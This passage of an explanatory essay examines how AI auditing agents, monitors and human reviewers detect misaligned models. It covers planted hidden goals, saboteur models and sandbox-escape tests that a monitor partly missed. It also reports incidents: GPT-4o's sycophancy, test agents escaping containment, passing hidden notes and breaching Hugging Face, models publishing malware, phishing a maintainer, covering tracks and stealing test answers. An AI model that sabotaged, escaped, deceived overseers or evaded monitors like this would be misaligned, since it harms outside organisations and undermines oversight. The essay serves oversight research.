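The grader's instructions matter too. Treutlein and colleagues had one model look for any flaw, however subtle, that might be a sign of sabotage, and it reported such flaws even in models that nobody had trained to sabotage. When they asked it to report only clear signs, such as destructive actions that couldn't be mistakes, it found none in those models and some in the sabotaging ones. An inspector makes a similar choice when she decides how much a single old dropping should worry her, but here someone had to decide in advance and write the decision down.

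AI systems can also build the tests. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that takes a behaviour, such as telling users what they want to hear, and writes and runs a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of the unsuccessful runs involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. This is a good result for known failures, since a researcher had named each behaviour beforehand.

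### Looking for a secret goal

Researchers plant flaws in AI models to test whether auditors can find them without being told what they are. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model with a secret goal of pleasing the automated graders used in training, even when this didn't help the user. One symptom was that it recommended bottled water too often. Three of four human teams worked out the goal. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internal activity and training data.

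Anthropic later gave AI agents the same puzzle. A single agent solved it 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and tended to get stuck on its first hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and another agent pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. That is about the same as the chance that at least one of four independent attempts would succeed (43%), if each had a 13% chance. The gain from using many agents may have been limited partly by mistakes they shared and partly by the difficulty of recognizing the right answer when one of them found it. Anthropic had also used the puzzle while developing the agents, which may have made them look better than they would on a new one.

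Another of Anthropic's agents holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once and looks for anything concerning. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours without being given a description of any of them. However, it did so by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person had to review.

That agent provides some of the better evidence that an automated auditor can find something nobody planted. It found what Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, in which long conversations with Claude Opus 4 drifted towards gratitude and joyful, almost meditative language. A designer is unlikely to have put this on a checklist of dangers. But the agent was only partly responsible for the finding, because people read the transcripts and decided it was worth reporting. The drift was also very obvious once a conversation had gone on long enough.

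### Fourteen hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test than one with a single secret goal, because it covers 14 planted behaviours. These include flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and growing steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The researchers trained each behaviour into four versions of a model, making 56 models. They planted the behaviours in two ways, by showing the model examples or by training it on documents that described the behaviour, and used two methods to teach the model not to confess.

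An investigator agent, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A language model judged whether any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. With this tool, a helper model wrote many different opening passages, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

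The agent's success rate varied widely by type of model. Across all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type, which had learned its behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded only 22.2% of the time on the hardest type, which had learned from examples and received the stronger training. No tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points for that type. Nobody knows which type a naturally occurring flaw would resemble, so the 58% isn't a forecast of what an audit would catch.

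Petri, with its standard set of scenarios, lowered the agent's overall success rate slightly, to 30.9%. The agent detected a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts, compared with 17 without them, but its successes with a model that withheld information to protect animals fell from 60 of 64 to 37. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and many of these only followed up Petri's suggestions. The endoscopists whose eyes moved less when software was marking polyps had a similar problem.

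Agents sometimes had the evidence and still missed the flaw. Petri's summaries of the model that grew steadily more enthusiastic described this behavior, but agents interpreted it as sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users. Another model tended to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A tool that reads internal activity pointed to the input and output format of programming contests, but agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one.

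For novel failures, this matters more than the success rates. A language model can describe a problem in any words, while the classifier at the rendering plant had only three categories. But the model may still mistake an unfamiliar problem for the most similar one it knows. People do this too, and Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test people on the same 56 models. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better.

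The test was easier in one way than looking for a novel failure, because the agent knew there was a flaw to find. An inspector who knows that every kitchen on her list has exactly one hidden fault will keep searching until she finds something. But the test was also unfair to the agent, because the scoring could penalise it for finding a real flaw that nobody had listed. The researchers hadn't removed whatever odd habits the original model had, and an agent that reported one of those instead of the planted behaviour would count as having failed.

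### Three saboteurs and two harmless models

Treutlein and colleagues tested a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, a researcher who does the same job in real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

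He identified all five correctly. He estimated a probability above 97% that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company, and below 50% for each harmless model. Working alone, the automated auditor identified only one saboteur.

In the other two, its scores and summaries for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but the evidence disappeared when it combined thousands of transcripts into average scores and an overall report. Suppose, for example, that ordinary transcripts average 3 out of 10 for misbehaviour and five of 2,100 score 10. Those five raise the average by less than 0.02. All the models in the test, including the harmless ones, also misbehaved erratically more often than Anthropic's released models do, which made a few more bad transcripts hard to notice in an average.

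Bowman found most of his evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The software had scored the transcripts, and he decided which to read. That decision is easier to explain than an inspector's practised eye, and an engineer could automate part of it by having the software report the worst transcripts separately instead of averaging them with the rest. Treutlein and colleagues think the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the models had been as well behaved as the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

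Besides scores for named problems such as sabotage, Petri gives one for "unprompted bizarre behavior", and many of the incriminating transcripts scored high on it. This score lets a reviewer report that something is odd without saying what is wrong, much as Chicago's inspectors could cite a dangerous hardwood floor under a general provision. But it depends on the grader's sense of what is normal, so a failure that looks ordinary will score low.

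The sabotage was a listed failure, since Petri already had a score for sabotaging Anthropic. Bowman knew what he was looking for, and nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide it. One of them wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". With one auditor and five models, the test can show that a person sometimes adds a great deal, but not how often. It also can't show what was in the low-scoring transcripts he had no time to read.

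### Scenarios on a list

An automated auditor can invent conversations, but people usually give it a starting scenario. Petri's standard scenarios in the AuditBench study mostly gave the model a chance to commit serious sabotage, so they were a poor way to discover excessive cheerfulness. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, which cover more situations, though people still choose most of what is tested.

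The model may also recognise that it is being tested. In 96% of cases in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. This is a little like American factories knowing which days the air monitors would run, although a model that mentions a test may not behave differently because of it. Petri 2.0 includes measures to make its scenarios more realistic. Anthropic has since released Dish, an add-on that can run tests with the instructions and surrounding software the model would have in real use. It has also linked Petri to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth, and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an outside non-profit that may think of scenarios Anthropic's own staff wouldn't.

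### Scanning millions of transcripts

Automated reviewers have their clearest advantage in searching very large numbers of transcripts after the fact. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

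Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. To save time, the company had used an AI agent to choose which transcripts to scan by searching for those in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent missed a set of them. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling material to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident in the missed transcripts.

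The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. At two minutes each, those 9.2 million transcripts would have taken one person about 150 years of full-time work.

Finding all four known incidents again is reassuring, but four is a small sample for estimating a detection rate. A method that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The search also covered only one kind of failure, so any misbehaviour that left no sign of internet access stayed among the 472 million transcripts Claude never read.

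Other tools are designed to reveal patterns that nobody has named in advance. Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024, has a language model summarise each conversation, then groups similar summaries and gives each group a title so that people can browse them. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic discover a network of accounts that were using Claude to write spam for search engines, a pattern that broke the rules even though no single conversation did.

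A moderator reading one conversation at a time would have had little chance of noticing that network, so grouping conversations is a real improvement in combining weak signs. However, the 94% figure comes from an easier task than finding novel failures, because the invented topics were common enough to form groups. Twenty strange conversations among a million might be placed in a large group of ordinary ones, under a title about spreadsheets. Grouping also relies on summaries, and a summary might leave out the one odd sentence in a conversation, just as the council's file left out the dropping that Alison squeezed.

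### When models write less down

Automated monitors rely heavily on the reasoning that models write as they work. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's December report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had predicted this kind of decline in an earlier AISI report, *Loss of Oversight*, based on 25 expert interviews.

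Models can now solve much harder problems without writing out any steps. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The earlier models AISI had tested managed only problems that would take about six minutes. This is close to tacit knowledge as Polanyi described it, except that the system under inspection has the knowledge and the reviewer can't read it. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

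AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. It tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without the usual safeguards. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of that model's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Including the 64% of runs in which the model refused, the figure was about 16%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. But it missed many others even though it was looking for escapes, so it would be a weak safeguard against failures that nobody has described to it.

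In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives the same concern as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has changed direction. The team had hoped to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but it now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

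The most relevant of these tools translates a language model's internal activity into ordinary text. At each step, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. One writes a description of the numbers, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain useful information about the original state.

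Auditors don't have to specify what the tool should look for, as they would with a detector built to recognise, say, deception. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's internal state indicated that it recognised it was being tested, although it hadn't written this down. The researchers confirmed such findings with independent methods. Auditors already knew that models sometimes recognise tests, so these were hidden instances of a known problem. But a free-text description could in principle reveal a problem that nobody had thought of.

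However, the descriptions aren't necessarily true. Training rewards reconstruction and doesn't directly reward descriptions that are accurate or even readable. Both models also start as copies of the one they describe. If the original doesn't distinguish two things internally, the numbers contain no difference for its copy to describe. Lindsey writes that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but that they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

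### An outside review of the argument

A developer has to combine the results of all these audits and monitors to judge whether its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates known from unknown misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer didn't intend. It argues that known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm and that severe, pervasive, undiscovered misalignment is "very unlikely". The second claim is based partly on experience with earlier models and partly on the company's own alignment assessment. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

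In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

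This criticism is important because a good result from Anthropic's audit is evidence of safety only if the same methods would have given a different result for a dangerous model. The reason METR gave the most weight to will also weaken as models become more capable.

METR's reviewers are human, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reading a company's account of its monitoring can expose gaps in the reasoning, but reviewers are unlikely to notice a strange line in a transcript because they see only the transcripts someone chose to include. METR expects different terms in future, and Anthropic has announced greater access for independent evaluators.

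### Scale against shared blind spots

The argument for automated reviewers is that an open-ended language model can read everything and doesn't need a fixed list of problems. As in the earlier worked example, reading everything can make up for a low chance of recognising any one case. The tests partly support this. Even when the automated auditor failed to identify a saboteur, it had produced evidence that a person could find, and no person could have produced and read 2,100 transcripts in two hours.

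The counterargument is that extensive reading helps little if the reviewer shares the blind spots of the system it reviews. The correlated errors that Kohli and others measured make this a real possibility, especially at a company that uses one family of models to grade, audit and monitor the next.

Tests with planted flaws are a poor way to decide between these arguments, and they probably favour the automated reviewer. Researchers plant a flaw by giving one model extra training that the reviewer never had, so the reviewer can detect that the model behaves differently from what it would expect. Treutlein and colleagues used a model closely related to the saboteurs as a judge, and it could recognise their sabotage because the extra training had changed them and not the judge. If both models had acquired the same blind spot from their common training, the reviewer would have no such difference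 to detect. For example, if both had learned that a certain kind of misleading reassurance was polite, the reviewer would not detect a problem.

Researchers could test this by planting the same flaw in the reviewer and the target, using the same training examples, and then measuring how much worse the reviewer detected it than a reviewer without that training. They could also include a reviewer from another company and a person who doesn't normally work with AI. If detection fell only slightly, a company would have good grounds for letting its models check each other. If it fell a lot, the company would have reason to pay some people to read ordinary transcripts that no model had flagged, even though they could read only a tiny share.

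## Who noticed new failures in AI systems

Researchers who plant a flaw in a model already know what an auditor should find. With real failures, nobody knows this in advance, but a good incident report can show what first suggested a problem, whether a person or a machine noticed it, and whether anyone acted on it.

### An update that felt slightly off

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of its GPT-4o model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

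The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's test questions, including those about behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talk at length with each new model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some of these testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results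 and launched the update.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday saw that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The testers, much like the track inspector who gets out of his truck, knew that something was wrong but not yet what. OpenAI now says their impressions were picking up a blind spot in its other measures. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) goes further in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title. He says the company's biggest miss was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers' vibe checks.

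That is easier to say afterwards. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers were uneasy, or how often they had been uneasy about updates that turned out fine. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. If at least one tester thought each update felt off, that feeling carried little information, and a company that always acted on it might never release anything.

The users were human too, but they favored the flawed update. Someone who gets one flattering answer may simply enjoy it. The A/B test was also a poor check on this update because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on such ratings. The model was likely to score well whether it had become more helpful or only more agreeable. Unlike the users, who were reacting to whether they liked the model, the testers were judging whether it behaved as it should.

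Sycophancy wasn't strictly a new failure. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discourages it, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the launch process had no test for it.

OpenAI promised to add a test for sycophancy. It also promised to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates. Letting impressions block a launch could help OpenAI catch failures it doesn't yet know about, which a sycophancy test isn't designed to find, because testers no longer have to name a problem for their doubts to count.

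### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the warning signs dated back to May.

On May 12, agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that was only supposed to supply them with software packages. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent doing this and saw agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network. The staff on call traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and found the improvised message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4, the agents' activity made the server unavailable.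 Responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt the server with some of the security holes closed and let cybersecurity tests resume on July 7. The leaders responsible for incidents still didn't understand that the message board existed or why it mattered. Agents were on the internet again on July 8, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13.

The June decision is perhaps the easiest to understand, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to look like hacking. Once responders had traced the alert to such a test, they had an innocent explanation for it. OpenAI doesn't say that they reasoned this way, but if they did, knowing what was normal made them less alert, as may have happened to the inspectors in Toronto who were used to seeing two screws.

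The May observation is better evidence that people can notice something new. OpenAI calls the later attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, so few people were probably looking for agents passing notes. OpenAI doesn't say whether a tool first drew the team's attention to them. But the observation had to reach somebody who could stop the tests, and OpenAI admits that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A moderator who finds a harm that no rule covers has the same difficulty.

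OpenAI learned what its agents had done partly by accident. On July 16 Hugging Face announced that unidentified AI agents had broken into its systems, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On July 19 OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, about odd activity on the same internal server. While investigating, OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned on July 20, nine days after the break-in began, that they had already been cancelled. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

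The agents had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI doesn't report that they used these credentials to interfere with the tool, but an automated alarm is less useful if the system it monitors can access its controls.

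OpenAI has monitors that read models' written reasoning, and it is now extending them to cover training and testing as well as everyday coding. It says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI built this version knowing what had happened, and it had already received an alert two weeks before the breach, so a new rule about responding to alerts may matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, whereas on June 27 the test kept running.

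### The break-in as Hugging Face saw it

At Hugging Face, automated review gave the first sign of a break-in. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how it uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security data. A combination of these signals exposed the break-in. The disclosure, dated Thursday, July 16, places the discovery earlier that week, so it took between two and five days.

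Hugging Face's detection of the break-in is a good example of a machine combining weak signs. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. But a break-in is a kind of failure that people already know to check for. Although Hugging Face had never dealt with an intruder that was an AI system acting alone, it could detect this one because it left the sort of traces that security teams already collect.

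It is less clear how fast anyone responded. The intruders spread through the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day, so the first warning may have sat unread for a while.

Hugging Face first gave the attack records to leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters couldn't distinguish a victim's requests from an attacker's, a problem that human investigators rarely cause. The company finished the work with an open-weight model on its own machines. Anyone who relies on automated reviewers for the worst cases should check beforehand that safety filters won't block those cases.

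### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic had no alarm for the incidents described in the previous section, in which its models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI made its disclosure on July 21, and Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents on July 23. By the next day it had identified three, the earliest from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments were involved, had known that the machines were online. Anthropic had been able to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

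In one incident, a model published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. PyPI's automated security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it, including a security company's scanner that checked such packages for malware. PyPI's software worked as intended, but the removal didn't alert Anthropic to what the model had done.

The transcripts contained plain signs of the problem. In all four runs of one incident, the model eventually wrote that the system it was attacking was real, then carried on. A person who read that would very probably have raised the alarm. But a person was unlikely to find it by chance, because the three incidents occupied only six of 141,006 runs. A random audit of 1% of the runs would have meant reading 1,410 transcripts, with about a 6% chance of including any of the six. An automated search was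 the right tool once somebody had thought to ask about internet access. Anthropic thought to ask because a competitor had published an embarrassing account of its own tests.

The news may have spread through Irregular, which tests models for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on July 27. OpenAI says Irregular notified it two days later of an incident involving OpenAI's models in a similar test. Neither company says that one discovery led to the other, but the timing suggests it. Axios reports that Meta has since disclosed a comparable incident.

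### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) detected an incident in its own tests while it was still happening. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a challenge on simulated computer networks. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer.

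The actions began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test started reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. The first warning therefore came up to three days late, from an alarm not designed to watch AI agents. The alarm caught a known warning sign, and people then identified the new problem behind it. If the agent hadn't used Tor, the alarm might not have gone off.

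Somebody outside AISI had probably become suspicious earlier. AISI says that a human maintainer refused the code, and that a member of the public who distrusted it opened it in an isolated environment. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that a user of GitHub, which hosted the project, publicly identified the code as malware. AISI doesn't say when any of this happened. But the agent responded to the public challenge by trying to cover its tracks, so the challenge must have come before AISI stopped the runs, which it did within an hour of the alarm. The people who prevented the worst outcome had never heard of the test. They presumably didn't know that a government institute was running the accounts, so they couldn't warn it.

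Readers of Mythos 5's reasoning see summaries written by a smaller model, and this model also reacted, though nobody had planned for it to. The Record reports that at one point it seems to have stopped summarising and written that it wouldn't help with deceiving people or evading security, before it resumed its work. AISI took this as support for the view that the reasoning was deceptive. A person reading along might have stopped at such an odd line, but AISI wasn't monitoring the runs as they happened.

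Afterwards, investigators reviewed all 122 runs, more than 212,000 messages, by combining automated scanning with expert reading. This failure was much more common than Anthropic's. Someone who read ten runs at random would have had a 59% chance of picking at least one with an unsanctioned action, but would have had to read over 17,000 messages on average.

AISI is now scanning about 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour. It is also tightening limits on internet access and introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen. It says that in several cases only human vigilance kept the agent from succeeding, and that vigilance might not stop a more capable agent.

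### Comparing the first signs

The table gives the earliest warning available to each organisation, with the delay counted from the start of the behaviour.

| Failure | First sign | Person or machine | Delay | Did anyone act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Testers felt the model was slightly off | People | None, as it came before launch | No |
| OpenAI's agents passing notes and going online | A team saw it happen | People | About two weeks after the first note | Not enough to stop it |
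| The same agents taking over a server | Security tool's alert | Machine | About a day | Staff investigated but let the test continue |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Language model sorting security data | Machine | Two to five days | Yes |
| Claude's access to real systems | OpenAI's disclosure, then a search of transcripts | People, then machine | About three months for the earliest | Yes |
| Agents' actions in AISI's tests | General network alarm | Machine | Up to three days | Yes, within an hour |

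Machines detected the first sign of a failure about as often as people did. The machines mostly detected known symptoms, such as unusual traffic or network probing, and people had to work out the cause. People watching the models noticed the first sign in two cases, both involving strange behaviour that had not yet broken anything.

Three of the six signs, including one from a machine, didn't stop the failure. The testers' impressions conflicted with good test results, and a cybersecurity test offered a reassuring explanation for the June alert. OpenAI hasn't said what happened to the team's observation in May. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but adding more human or machine reviewers would not have helped much in these three, because somebody already had the warning.

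These cases don't show that AI systems are bad at noticing other AI systems' failures, because few were assigned to look for them. OpenAI says its reasoning monitors had concentrated on its staff's coding work and not on research tests, and AISI had no live monitoring of its agents. The automated reviewers that were running had a narrower job than looking for new failures. While OpenAI was training the model that later did most of the damage at Hugging Face, an automated grader whose job was to check for correct answers rewarded an agent that had broken into the place where the right answer was stored and copied it.

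Human readers might start with transcripts of agents given impossible tasks, even if no machine has flagged them, because these agents seem more likely to try something nobody expected. OpenAI's investigation found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 tasks, out of 898 in its cybersecurity test, that no model has ever solved. AISI also found that mistakes in its instructions had sometimes led an agent to believe there was no legitimate solution.

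### Failures missing from the record

All of these cases come from organisations that chose to publish them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, shows how much that choice matters. METR took 24 of the cases from public documents, and 21 of those come from Anthropic's reports on its own models. This is more likely because Anthropic publishes more than because its models misbehave more often. Another 18 came from METR's own tests, where it quickly reviewed over 100 instances of cheating and picked the most interesting. Companies may also publish for reasons unrelated to safety. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* mentions commentators who wondered whether the developers' disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful products.

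Hindsight also distorts the comparison. After a failure, investigators look for people who had doubts and alerts that someone dismissed, and they usually find some. Nobody does the same search after an update that went well, so the record may make unease look like a more reliable warning than it is. The record also understates the value of routine automated tests, because problems they catch before launch seldom become incidents.

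METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. The log would be even more useful if it included doubts and alerts that didn't uncover a problem, because it would then show how often each kind of warning is right.

Even a complete log would have the selective labels problem, because it could contain only failures that somebody had noticed. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. It observes that no agent in its 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue.
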